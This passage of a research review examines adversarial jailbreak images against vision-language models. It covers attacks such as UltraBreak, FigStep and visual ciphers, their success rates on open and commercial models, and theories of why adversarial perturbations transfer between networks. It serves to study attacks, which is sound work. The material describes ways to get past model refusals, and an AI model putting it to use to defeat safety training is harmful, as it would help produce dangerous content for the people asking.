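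Even so, some of the image's effect may come from simply having a picture. The researchers also tested a simpler version of the image, which they considered too specific to the surrogate to transfer. On SafeBench, it still raised GLM-4.1V's rate from 7.6% with the reworded text alone to 47.6%. On AdvBench, it reached only 9.4% on that model, compared with 30.0% for the full version, so the way the image is made also matters. Testing the reworded requests with an ordinary photograph would show how much of the effect comes from having any picture.

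The judge is another possible weakness. Cui and colleagues used a classifier from the HarmBench project to judge whether answers were harmful. Schaeffer and colleagues had tried one too but did not rely on it because it often disagreed with their own reading of the answers. Cui and colleagues therefore also scored the AdvBench answers with StrongREJECT, which rates how specific and convincing an answer is from 0 to 1. The average over the same four models rose from 0.06 without an attack to 0.45 with UltraBreak, so many of the answers were useful to the person asking, not just free of refusal phrases. But the scores with UltraBreak varied a lot, from 0.79 on LLaVA-1.6 and 0.55 on Qwen-VL-Chat to 0.27 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.19 on GLM-4.1V.

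UltraBreak therefore weakens the case for the strongest reading of Schaeffer and colleagues' result, that jailbreak images transfer only between nearly identical models. But it doesn't contradict their measurements. The older attacks that Cui and colleagues tested failed to transfer, much as Schaeffer and colleagues' attacks had.

### Images that contain a written request

Another attack, FigStep, can get past refusals by putting harmful instructions into an image as legible text and asking the model to act on them. It needs no gradients or surrogate model, because any model that can read the text can follow it. The same image may work on several models because they can all read it and their safety training covered typed requests better than requests shown in images. Its success doesn't necessarily mean that the models share a weakness to particular pixel patterns.

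In Cui and colleagues' test on SafeBench, FigStep succeeded 66.5% of the time on average across the five open models, close to UltraBreak's 71.1%. It did better than UltraBreak on two of them, including GLM-4.1V, where it reached 88.3%. On LLaVA-1.6, FigStep lowered the rate from 80.3% to 47.9%, perhaps because that model is worse at reading text in images. FigStep needs a new image for every request, while UltraBreak uses one image for all of them.

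Images can also convey a harmful request through symbols, objects or puzzles instead of ordinary writing. Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tested such images on six frontier VLMs in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*. In one comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5 complied 40.9% of the time when requests were encoded in a cipher made of visual symbols, but 10.7% of the time with an equivalent text cipher. They conclude that safety training on text does not automatically extend to requests that arrive as images.

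Optimised and legible images aren't always distinct. UltraBreak's image developed shapes that resemble letters, and Cui and colleagues think these shapes help it transfer because VLMs learn to read during training.

### Tests on commercial models in 2026

The most recent test of optimised images on large commercial models dates from September and October 2026. In *Jailbreak Connectivity*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) made images on the open model Qwen3-VL and tested them on GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with GPT-6 as the judge. Their attack succeeded 41.9% of the time on GPT-5.6 and 47.1% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 17.3% and 19.7% for FigStep.

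These figures are higher than UltraBreak's on GPT-5, but they do not measure transfer in the strict sense. The attack uses small classifiers to predict how each victim model will react to an image. They learn from that model's responses to earlier images. On InternVL3.5, an open model, removing one classifier cut the success rate from 70.0% to 54.9%, and removing the other cut it to 39.3%.

The researchers compared the two commercial models' results with FigStep but not with unattacked requests, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Success is also easier in some categories. GPT-5.6's rate was 59.8% for financial advice and 56.1% for legal opinions, compared with 20.6% for illegal activity. Cui and colleagues had excluded legal, financial and health questions from SafeBench because it is debatable whether answering them is harmful. But these categories can't explain the whole result, because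 the rate for malware was 44.5%.

The same study contains stronger evidence of transfer between open models. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran FORCE, which does not learn from the target models' responses. Images made with FORCE on Qwen3-VL succeeded 66.1% of the time on InternVL3.5 and 74.6% on Gemma 3. Those two models each complied with only about 5% of the same requests in plain text. Oddly, the images worked slightly better on Gemma 3 than on Qwen3-VL itself (72.5%). As with UltraBreak, there is no comparison with an ordinary picture.

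Another approach optimises the image on a public encoder alone, as most recognition attacks do. *Text-Anchored Semantic Perturbations for Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports success rates of 52.3% and 68.9% on two commercial models, one of them a version of Gemini. The attack works with more than one family of surrogate encoders. Its average success rate across three sets of requests was 60.0% with CLIP, 55.0% with BLIP and 50.0% with SigLIP. But its lead on the two commercial models was only 4.8 and 3.6 percentage points, so a competing attack must have scored about 48% and 65%. Either several methods now transfer to these models, or the models answer many of the requests even without an adversarial image.

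## Why do separately trained networks share adversarial weaknesses at all?

Attacks probably transfer because networks trained on similar data rely on many of the same patterns, including some that people don't notice. A change that disturbs those patterns in one network also disturbs them in another. Researchers developed this explanation and several others by studying image classifiers, mostly between 2014 and 2021. The explanations overlap, and none covers every case.

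### The first transfer results

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported transfer in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They split MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two halves of 30,000 images and trained small networks on each. Adversarial images that fooled one network every time also fooled a differently sized network trained on the same half in 26.2% of cases, and a network of the original size trained on the other half in 5.9%. Random noise of similar strength caused errors in 2.4% of cases on the latter network. With stronger perturbations, the two transfer rates rose to 98% and 43%, while noise still caused errors in under 3% of cases.

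Two networks can share weaknesses without sharing any training images. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, confirmed this by training models on five separate sets of 10,000 digit images. Adversarial images made for one neural network fooled the others at least 49% of the time. Among logistic regression models, which are simple linear classifiers, the rate was over 94%. Images also transferred between different kinds of model, but unevenly. A decision tree misread 87% of the images made for logistic regression, while a neural network misread at most 38% of the images made for any one kind of model.

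*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested larger networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Untargeted images made for one of five networks fooled each of the others 61 to 95% of the time, compared with 14 to 33% for random noise of similar strength. Perturbations about a twentieth as strong still fooled the network they were made for every time, but fooled the others at most 16% of the time. Targeted images made on a single network produced the chosen label on another at most 4% of the time. Optimising on four networks at once raised this to between 11% and 46% on the fifth. Attacks on VLMs now rely on the same benefit from ensembles.

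### Gradient alignment

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, showed how transfer depends on the angle between two models' gradients. Suppose the attacker wants to raise the victim's loss ℓ, meaning its error on the correct label. Let g be the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels. For a small perturbation δ,

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + g^\top \delta$$

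The attacker doesn't know g, so they use the surrogate's gradient ĝ instead. If the perturbation may have a total length of e (the square root of the sum of its squared changes), the best choice on the surrogate is a step of length e along ĝ. Putting that step into the formula gives the change in the victim's loss:

$$\Delta\ell \;\approx\; e\,\frac{g^\top \hat g}{\|\hat g\|} \;=\; e\,\|g\|\cos\theta$$

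Here θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with full access to the victim would step along g itself, so the cosine would be 1 and the loss would rise by e‖g‖. The cosine is therefore the share of the white-box effect that transfers. An attack also does more damage when the victim's gradient is large.

Even a small cosine can matter, because images have so many dimensions. In the 150,528 dimensions of a 224 × 224 image, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√150,528, or about 0.0026. A cosine of 0.05 is about 19 standard deviations above zero, so it would almost never arise by chance. At that cosine, 5% of the white-box effect transfers, so the attacker needs a perturbation about 20 times as long to do the same damage. This is often feasible because a white-box attack may need only a tiny perturbation.

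Liu and colleagues measured average cosines of 0.01 to 0.04 between the gradients of their ImageNet networks, called the gradients almost orthogonal, and concluded that aligned directions don't explain transfer at this scale. But for images of about this size, those values are roughly 4 to 16 standard deviations above zero. The true chance level is probably somewhat higher, because real gradients aren't spread evenly over all directions. According to the formula, cosines this small would require perturbations 25 to 100 times as strong as a white-box attack needs. Liu and colleagues' images transferred at less than 20 times the strength that fooled the surrogate, so the formula seems to underestimate transfer. It assumes that the gradient stays the same along the perturbation, but they found that it changes a lot.

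Demontis and colleagues tested the formula on classifiers that tell handwritten eights from nines, training surrogates and victims on separate sets of 5,900 images. Pairs with better-aligned gradients had more similar adversarial perturbations, and a larger share of the white-box effect transferred between them. The same was true of classifiers that detect Android malware.

The main weakness of this explanation is that it doesn't account for why the gradients of separately trained networks align. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had already suggested a reason in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They argued that neural networks behave almost linearly, and that networks trained for the same task all resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data. In a linear classifier with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, changing every input by ε in the right direction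 shifts the output by εmn. The shift grows with the number of inputs, so changes too small to see can add up to a large effect.

To test this, they made adversarial digits on one network and gave them to a linear classifier. When both models got a digit wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% when the second model was a strongly non-linear type of network. Agreement was much lower on ImageNet. When adversarial images made on one of Liu and colleagues' networks also fooled another, the two networks gave the same wrong label in only 15 to 21% of cases. That is far above chance with 1,000 categories, but low enough to help explain why targeted attacks transfer less well.

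Later work found that networks are less linear than Goodfellow and colleagues assumed. Many networks are made of many linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an adversarial step crosses more of these pieces than a step in a random direction. The paper treats this result as refuting the linear explanation. The result does refute the claim that an image and its adversarial version lie on the same piece, but a linear approximation could still be useful if neighbouring pieces slope in similar directions.

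Researchers still use gradient alignment in 2026. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* gives a proof that its method of matching groups of patches transfers better than a simpler one. But the proof covers a single gradient step and assumes a particular relation between the surrogates' gradients and the victim's, so it doesn't explain why that relation holds.

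### Patterns that people don't notice

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offered a reason for the alignment. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to match the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho > 0$$

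It is robust if it still tends to match after the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Some features are useful but not robust. For example, a faint texture might be common in photos of cats and rare in photos of dogs, yet easy to add or remove without anyone noticing. Ordinary training rewards accuracy alone, so a network learns to use such textures as readily as ears and tails. Two networks trained on similar photos would learn many of the same textures, so an attack that alters those textures would work on both.

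Their key experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. For each training image, they chose another class, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and labelled it with the new class. A picture that everyone would recognise as a dog might now have the label "cat". They then trained a new network on only these mislabelled images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

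The new network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, every image of a given class got the same wrong label, so every dog might be labeled a cat. A network that learned from visible shapes would then do worse than chance on ordinary images, but this one was still right 43.7% of the time. The tiny perturbations must therefore have contained information that also helps classify ordinary photographs.

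Ilyas and colleagues also connected this to transfer by training networks of five architectures on mislabelled images made with one standard network, ResNet-50. ResNet-50's adversarial images most often fooled the architectures that learned most from the mislabelled images. This is consistent with transfer depending on shared features, though five architectures are a small sample.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, replied that some adversarial images exploit flaws in one classifier rather than real patterns in the data. He constructed perturbations that don't transfer, and found that a network can't learn to classify ordinary images from them. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such bugs exist. Nakkiran's result limits their explanation of why adversarial images exist, but it supports their explanation of transfer, because the perturbations with no useful pattern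 didn't transfer.

Another reply, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, suggested that the new network was recovering the old one from its answers, which is called distillation. Ilyas and colleagues answered that the experiment works across architectures, so the new network can't be copying the old one's weights and could only be picking up the features the old one used, as they had proposed. They added that if a network's answers were enough, Nakkiran's perturbations should have worked too.

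*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that fragile features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones, and uses this idea to make targeted attacks that transfer well.

### Shared adversarial directions

An image usually has adversarial perturbations in many different directions. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) estimated the number of these directions and how many of them two models share. It counted directions at right angles to one another, so that none is a combination of the others.

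Only a limited number of mutually perpendicular directions can produce successful perturbations. Suppose a perturbation succeeds if it has at least a fraction α of the effect of a step along the gradient. If k mutually perpendicular directions all succeed, each has a cosine of at least α with the gradient. The squares of these cosines can't add up to more than 1, so k is at most 1/α². If 15% of the full effect is enough, there can be up to 44 such directions.

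Tramèr and colleagues studied two simple MNIST networks and found an average of about 44 directions that fooled the first network, 25 of which also fooled the second. Random combinations of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. Two models that share this many adversarial directions will often fail on the same image, even if each also has weaknesses of its own.

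They also measured how far an image can move before it crosses a model's decision boundary and the model changes its answer. In most cases this distance was greater than the gap between two models' boundaries. A perturbation that goes somewhat past the first model's boundary will therefore usually cross the second's as well. This explains why stronger perturbations transfer better, as Szegedy and colleagues had found.

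However, the overlap was much smaller between convolutional networks, then the standard type for images. The researchers found about 15 directions, of which only 2 transferred. They also built a variant of MNIST on which adversarial images didn't transfer between linear and quadratic models. So two accurate models can each be easy to fool without sharing weaknesses.

The number of directions also depends on the budget. Doubling the allowed length of the perturbation halves the α it needs, which allows four times as many directions. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) tested a related idea by confining attacks to randomly chosen subspaces of the image space. For the ℓ∞ budgets common in attacks on VLMs, success depended on a single quantity:

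$$\epsilon \times \frac{\text{dimensions available to the attack}}{\text{dimensions of the image}}$$

An attack restricted to a tenth of the dimensions thus needs about ten times the budget. A linear classifier would behave the same way, so this is evidence for the linear view. It also means adversarial perturbations aren't confined to a few special directions, and a count such as 44 isn't a fixed property of a model.

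### Smooth surrogates and shared knowledge

In Demontis and colleagues' tests, simpler surrogates produced attacks that transferred better, even when trained on a fifth of the usual data. A complex model's loss has many small peaks that depend on the exact training images. An attack that climbs one succeeds on the surrogate but fails on a victim that lacks that peak. A smoother model has fewer such peaks, so the attack has to use broader trends that the victim probably shares. Liu and colleagues saw something similar around one photograph, where one network had a small pocket of wrong answers that the other four lacked.

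*Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) found further evidence on ImageNet. Training a surrogate to match another model's outputs made its attacks transfer better and its loss flatter around both ordinary and altered images. But the surrogate became more like another model as well as smoother, so either change could explain the improvement. Even if smoothness is responsible, it mainly explains why some surrogates work better than others, not why networks share weaknesses at all.

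*Uncovering the Connections Between Adversarial Transferability and Knowledge Transferability* (2020) links attacks to transfer learning, in which developers reuse what a model learned on one task for another. It proves that when attacks transfer well between two models, knowledge tends to transfer well too, and vice versa. This suggests that shared weaknesses come with shared useful knowledge, as we would expect if Ilyas and colleagues' explanation is right. But the proof relates two measures of similarity and doesn't show that one causes the other.

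### Concepts packed into too few dimensions

The newest explanation is based on superposition, the idea that a network may represent more concepts than its internal vectors have dimensions. The directions for different concepts then can't all be at right angles, so the presence of one concept slightly changes how strongly the network detects others. This interference stays small in ordinary images because they contain few concepts.

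An attacker can combine many small overlaps between the directions a network uses for different concepts. Suppose the direction for "dog" has a cosine of 0.1 with the directions for 100 other concepts. Raising each of the 100 by 0.1 raises the reading for "dog" by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, though each change is small. The 100 concepts only have to overlap with "dog" inside the network. Unlike the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues describe, they need not be evidence of a dog in real photographs, which seems to make the experiment with mislabelled images harder to explain by superposition alone.

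*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) tested whether superposition and robustness affect each other in toy models, and found that changing either one changed the other. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, the researchers could test only the effect of robustness on superposition, because they had no way to control superposition in a real network.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) shows that superposition alone was enough to make models vulnerable in synthetic settings where the researchers controlled it precisely. A standard attack found perturbations that matched the ones the researchers calculated from the overlaps between features. Models trained on similar data developed similar overlaps, so the same perturbation could work on several of them. The evidence comes from small artificial networks, so it remains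 uncertain how much of the transfer between large networks these overlaps explain.

### What the explanations predict

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) points out that several earlier papers trace failed transfer to some mismatch in the models' internal geometry. The explanations are therefore hard to tell apart using existing pairs of models. Their predictions differ more for better models and for models trained on different data. Most entries in the middle column below are inferences from the explanations, not claims in the original papers.

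| Explanation | As models improve | If the training data differ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient alignment | No prediction by itself | Attacks transfer if the gradients still align |
| Patterns people don't notice | More transfer, if better models find more of the same patterns | Attacks transfer if both datasets contain the patterns |
| Shared adversarial directions | More transfer, if the models' boundaries move closer together | Attacks transfer if the boundaries stay close |
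| Smooth surrogates | More transfer only if training makes surrogates smoother | Smooth surrogates still work best |
| Shared knowledge | More transfer, if better models learn more widely useful features | Less transfer as the tasks have less in common |
| Superposition | Unclear, since larger models have more dimensions but also more concepts | Less transfer as the overlaps between concepts differ |

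Ilyas and colleagues' explanation and the one based on shared knowledge give the clearest reasons to expect more transfer as models improve, especially if better models also represent images more similarly. But this expectation assumes that improvement means higher accuracy. A model that improved by learning to ignore fragile patterns would lose some of the weaknesses it shares with others.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026) complicates that last point. It compared ordinary image classifiers with robust ones, which had been trained on adversarial images. The image regions where small changes mattered most barely overlapped between two ordinary classifiers, or between an ordinary and a robust one. They did overlap between robust classifiers, even those with different architectures. Attacks also transferred better between these classifiers, and a basic gradient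 attack did about as well as the best method designed for transfer. Robust training may remove the weaknesses peculiar to each model and leave the shared ones, which would make individual models harder to fool but their remaining failures more alike.

*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (September 2026), a study of classifiers that detect faked images, provides the best recent evidence on the role of training data. Transfer depended mainly on how the surrogate and victim were related. Sharing a backbone, the network that extracts features from the image, mattered more for one attack, while sharing pretraining and training data mattered more for another. The study didn't measure gradients or representations, so its results fit several of the explanations. They do suggest that a victim that resists attacks made on one surrogate may still be vulnerable to attacks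 made on another that is more like it.

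## Why does one kind of adversarial image carry over better than the other?

Recognition attacks probably transfer better because they give an image a meaning that other models' encoders also detect, while most jailbreak images exploit details of one model's projector and language model. This explanation is inferred from several separate studies. The main alternative is that the usual optimisation method overfits jailbreak images to the surrogate.

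### Two networks that compute the same function

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues try to explain why jailbreak images had failed to transfer, even though text attacks on language models and pixel attacks on classifiers often transfer. They distinguish data-space attacks, which change an input that models share, such as a sentence, from representation-space attacks, which change one model's internal vectors. They argue that data-space attacks can transfer, but representation-space attacks do so only if the models' representations line up.

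Their proof uses a simple network. It turns an input x into a representation φ(x), a vector of H numbers, and computes its output with a fixed readout vector w:

$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

A second network holds the same information in different coordinates. An invertible matrix Q relates the two:

$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^\top w$$

The second network's output is then w·QQ⁻¹φ(x), which equals w·φ(x). The two networks give the same output for every input, including altered ones, so a data-space attack has the same effect on both.

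A representation-space attack adds a vector d to the representation instead. This changes the first network's output by w·d and the second's by w·(Qd). The two changes are equal for every d only if both networks have the same readout vector (Qᵀw = w).

For example, suppose networks A and B each represent an image with two numbers, one for "dog" and one for "outdoors", and output the number for "dog". Network A puts "dog" first, and network B puts it second. Adding 1 to the first number raises network A's output by 1 but doesn't change network B's output.

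Gupta and colleagues then ask what happens if Q is a random rotation or reflection. For a perturbation of fixed length, the best attack on the first network points along w. The share of its effect that transfers is:

$$R = \frac{w \cdot Qw}{\|w\|^2} = \cos\theta$$

Here θ is the angle between w and Qw. Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so R is usually tiny:

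$$\mathbb{E}|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}, \qquad \Pr\big(|R| \ge t\big) \le 2\,e^{-(H-1)t^2/2}$$

Many language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters use vectors of length H = 4,096. The expected size of R is then about 0.012, so the attack typically keeps about 1% of its effect. The chance that R reaches 0.1 in size is below 3 in a billion. R is negative half the time, and the attack then pushes the second network's output the wrong way. A stronger perturbation pushes it further in that direction.

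The proof shows that two models can behave identically and still not share representation-space attacks. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks never compute exactly the same function and differ by more than a rotation, so experiments are needed to show whether the result holds for them.

### Tests on classifiers and language models

The first test used ten image classifiers with the same architecture, trained from different random seeds. The researchers optimised a single perturbation to make 20 CIFAR-10 images of one class look like another. When they added it to the pixels, it worked almost as well on networks not used in the optimisation. Perturbations added to the internal activations worked on the attacked networks but hardly ever on the others, even when optimised on seven networks at once. Only those added at the first layer sometimes transferred a little, perhaps because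 the networks have diverged less by that point.

This result is partly unsurprising. Nothing in training fixes the order of a network's internal units, so the seventh unit in one network may have the same function as the fortieth in another, as in the dog example. The pixel perturbations were also large. Assuming pixel values ran from 0 to 1, the smallest perturbation limit was about 64/255, four times the usual limit in attacks on VLMs.

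For language models, the researchers used soft prompts, which are learned vectors that enter the model alongside the vectors for the user's words. They optimised these to make one model comply with harmful requests, then tried them on other models with vectors of the same length. Across eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, the soft prompts almost never worked on a model other than the one attacked. But the optimisation was unstable and its success varied a lot between runs, which the researchers say limits their conclusions.

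They then used text to attack 16 VLMs from the Prismatic suite, on which Schaeffer and colleagues had seen jailbreak images fail. They optimised each string on two surrogate VLMs and tried it on the other 14. Success rates on the latter ranged from 0 to 100%, and were often higher when the target had the same language model as the surrogates. The choice of vision encoder made little or no difference, as expected, since the models received no image. The experiment confirms that these VLMs share weaknesses to text, but it provides little evidence about how well image attacks transfer.

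The most informative result comes from a positive control, in which the researchers fine-tuned one small Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved copies along the way, producing 13 closely related models. Soft prompts did transfer between these, often with no loss of effect. Given the same passages, every pair of copies had a cosine similarity above 0.9 between their internal vectors, while pairs of independently developed models were below 0.05. Some of the independent pairs still scored up to 0.99 on CKA, a similarity measure that ignores rotations. Such pairs seem to arrange their inputs similarly but in different coordinates, as in the proof.

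The fine-tuned copies also share nearly all their weights, so this control can't show that aligned coordinates caused the transfer. A better test is to translate between the coordinates of two different models. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) did this with steering vectors, which are directions that change a model's behaviour when added to its activations. Vectors from small language models kept their effect in larger ones after passing through a learned linear map with an offset. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) also found that a direction affecting unsafe behaviour carried over to larger models through a linear map learned only on harmless inputs. Both results suggest that differing coordinates are an obstacle to transfer and that a fairly simple translation can remove it. Each pair of models in *PRISM* came from the same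 family, though, so unrelated models may be harder to translate between.

An attack's entry point doesn't settle whether it transfers. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* reports that text attacks that give the model a persona transfer far more often than those written in cipher, although both are data-space attacks. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) tested harmless soft prompts on a different version of the VLM they came from. On 18 of 20 datasets, the soft prompts worked better there than written descriptions of them, even though the descriptions were ordinary text. Most of the soft prompts' value was still specific to the original model.

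### Is an image an attack on representations?

All VLMs receive the same pixels, but the language model inside each one receives only the vectors from its own projector. Gupta and colleagues therefore treat a jailbreak image as a representation-space attack rather than a data-space attack. For the language model, an image is a change to its internal activations, which the researchers compare to a brain implant. The later conference version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, puts more weight on the projector, arguing that the same change to an image becomes nearly perpendicular vectors in different VLMs because their projectors are not aligned.

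The researchers compared how several VLMs represent 100 ordinary pictures. Just after the projector, no two VLMs represented the pictures similarly. By the language model's last layer, VLMs with the same language model represented them very similarly again. The researchers then skipped the encoder and projector and directly optimised the vectors that enter the language model. These attacks did transfer to other VLMs, so the researchers conclude that the projector blocks transfer.

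This agrees with Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that a jailbreak image had no effect on a second VLM that had the same parts but a differently trained projector. But it probably depends on the VLMs having related language models, because soft prompts, which enter the language model at the same point, failed to transfer between independently developed models. An attack on these vectors also has more freedom than an attack on pixels, because it may find vectors that no real image could produce.

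Projectors change how a model arranges images. *Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared each image's nearest neighbours before and after projection in three open VLMs. About half of the neighbours changed in LLaVA and Idefics2, and nearly 90% changed in Qwen2.5-VL. A rotation would have kept every neighbour, so these projectors do much more than change coordinates. The change isn't necessarily a loss. In a search for photographs of the same bird species, Qwen2.5-VL's vectors produced a match among the top five results 26% of the time after projection, up from 12% before.

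However, low cosines after the projector can't explain the failure by themselves. If we rotated a projector's output and built the reverse rotation into the language model, the new VLM would answer every image exactly as before. Every jailbreak image would still work on it, even though the cosine between the two models' projected vectors would be close to zero. This follows from the first half of Gupta and colleagues' own proof. For a jailbreak image to fail to transfer, the two VLMs must also respond differently to it once their language models have processed it.

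One plausible reason is that developers train projectors on ordinary pictures. Two VLMs can respond similarly to photographs of dogs but differently to coloured static, because training doesn't require them to treat static alike. This would explain why a jailbreak image made for one VLM doesn't work on another, even when both describe photographs equally well.

Projectors can't fully explain why images fail to transfer either. Meta's Chameleon has no projector, yet Rando and colleagues' jailbreak images failed to transfer from its smaller version to its larger one. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the two versions may represent images too differently for the attack to carry over, but they didn't test models like Chameleon.

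### Why recognition attacks transfer anyway

The best recognition attacks succeed on commercial models more than half the time, even though they pass through the same projectors. They should fail too if every adversarial image behaved like a representation-space attack. Gupta and colleagues note that the image attacks known to transfer differ from the ones they studied. Some put visible meaning into the picture, some only provoke generally toxic output, and some target one particular answer instead of working for any request. The researchers say it's unclear which difference matters most.

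The aim of the optimisation probably matters most. Let E be the victim's encoder and P its projector. A recognition attack tries to make the altered image x + δ resemble a target image t to many encoders, including E. If it succeeds, then

$$E(x+\delta) \approx E(t) \quad\Rightarrow\quad P\big(E(x+\delta)\big) \approx P\big(E(t)\big)$$

The language model now receives almost the same vectors as it would for a real picture of the target, and it has been trained to describe such pictures. The same projector P handles both images, so its choice of coordinates doesn't matter, and transfer requires only that the encoders represent images similarly.

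A jailbreak image has no such target. The optimiser searches for any picture whose projected vectors make the surrogate's language model comply. There is no ordinary picture that all VLMs have learned to treat as an instruction to stop refusing, so whether the picture works can depend on quirks of the surrogate's projector and language model. In another VLM, the same picture produces vectors that may have no particular meaning.

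This explanation also accounts for some of the exceptions. Pictures of written requests and UltraBreak's letter-like shapes may work on many models because those models have all learned to read text. On this view, a jailbreak image transfers to the extent that other models can also recognize its content.

Some direct evidence suggests that encoders agree in the way recognition attacks need. *One Attack to Fool Them All* used 1,000 captioned photographs to compare the last five layers of two CLIP encoders with those of the encoders in LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL3.5. The encoders were similar across several late layers, and some pairs were more similar slightly before the final layer than at it. The researchers then built an attack that aligns images across these late layers. With three CLIP encoders as surrogates, its average success rate on ten commercial models was 77.1%, compared with 44.0%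 for FOA-Attack. The new attack made other changes too, so using the late layers may not explain all of the improvement.

But moving an image towards a target in one encoder doesn't guarantee that other networks will detect the target. In *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, Yang and Zhou (2026) attacked six encoders one at a time and used an independent image classifier to check whether the altered images showed evidence of the target. They calibrated the check with images that were half source and half a real picture of the target, which scored about 5.4.

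Images made on ordinary CLIP scored only about 0.8, even with a budget of 64/255. The rise in CLIP's own target score had almost no correlation (−0.04 to 0) with the evidence for the independent classifier. For encoders trained to resist adversarial images, the correlation was between 0.24 and 0.51, and images made on the best of them scored 5.2. An attack on one ordinary encoder therefore seems to change the image mostly in ways specific to that encoder.

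This narrows the explanation but doesn't refute it. Recognition attacks made on a single CLIP encoder do transfer poorly, and most of the successful ones use several encoders. Yang and Zhou used a simple attack with a text target, and they judged the results with a classifier rather than the encoder of a VLM. A classifier could also miss a meaning that many VLM encoders detect in an image. Recognition attacks seem to transfer through whatever VLM encoders have in common, which may not be what people would call the meaning of a picture.

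*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) contrasts two scenarios. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, all successful networks end up with roughly the same internal representations, while in the "snowflakes" scenario they work equally well with very different ones. Gupta and colleagues use this contrast to suggest that language models resemble the first scenario and the vision side of VLMs the second. The success of recognition attacks suggests that encoders have more in common than this implies, enough to share many mistakes. The projectors fit the snowflakes scenario better.

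### Overfitting as a rival explanation

Cui and colleagues attribute the failure of jailbreak images to how they are optimised. The usual method adjusts an image until the surrogate is likely to begin its answer with particular words. They argue that this produces a rough loss surface, where small changes to the image change the loss abruptly. The optimiser then settles in a narrow dip that exists only in the surrogate, so the image fails on other models. This explanation does not involve coordinates or projectors. When they plotted the loss for slightly different images, the usual objective gave sharp peaks and scattered low points, while rewarding answers with a similar meaning gave a smoother surface.

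Lin and colleagues found the same fragility in attacks on LLaVA-1.5. A very small change to the model's weights, or to the image in the direction that raises the loss, was enough to stop the attack working. They also mixed the activations from a jailbreak image with those from an ordinary picture. At the 31st layer, the attack still worked when 40% of the mixture came from the ordinary picture, but at the 11th layer it worked only when that share was less than 10%. As the optimisation went on, the attack depended increasingly on fine-grained patterns that carry little of a picture's visible content. These results are as would be expected if the image were fitted too closely to one model.

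Cui and colleagues tested their explanation by removing parts of UltraBreak. The constraints in the table keep the image working when someone moves or resizes it and discourage pixel-level noise. The figures for other models are averages over four open VLMs.

| Version | Surrogate, SafeBench | Other models, SafeBench | Surrogate, AdvBench | Other models, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded request, no image | 15.9% | 40.8% | 10.2% | 25.5% |
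| Image without constraints | 89.8% | 52.0% | 63.3% | 29.9% |
| Image with the usual word-for-word objective | 72.4% | 55.8% | 57.7% | 40.2% |
| Full UltraBreak image | 81.6% | 71.8% | 72.7% | 57.6% |

On SafeBench, the image without constraints did best on the surrogate but much worse than the full version on other models, which is a typical sign of overfitting. The pattern is less clear on AdvBench, where the full version did best on the surrogate too.

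The table also casts doubt on roughness as the main cause. According to Cui and colleagues, the constraints make the loss surface rougher, and the new objective smooths it again. If roughness decided transfer, the image made with the new objective and no constraints should have transferred better than the one made with constraints and the usual objective, but it transferred worse on both sets of requests. The constraints seem to help mainly by steering the image towards patterns that other models recognise, such as the letter-like shapes, although the new objective clearly adds to the effect.

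Overfitting also does not easily explain the difference between the two kinds of attack, because recognition attacks overfit too. Optimising recognition attacks on several surrogate models largely solves that problem, but Schaeffer and colleagues optimised jailbreak images on eight VLMs at once and still saw no transfer to models outside the ensemble. An image has hundreds of thousands of adjustable colour values, so it may exploit a separate quirk in each of the eight models rather than a weakness they share with a ninth.

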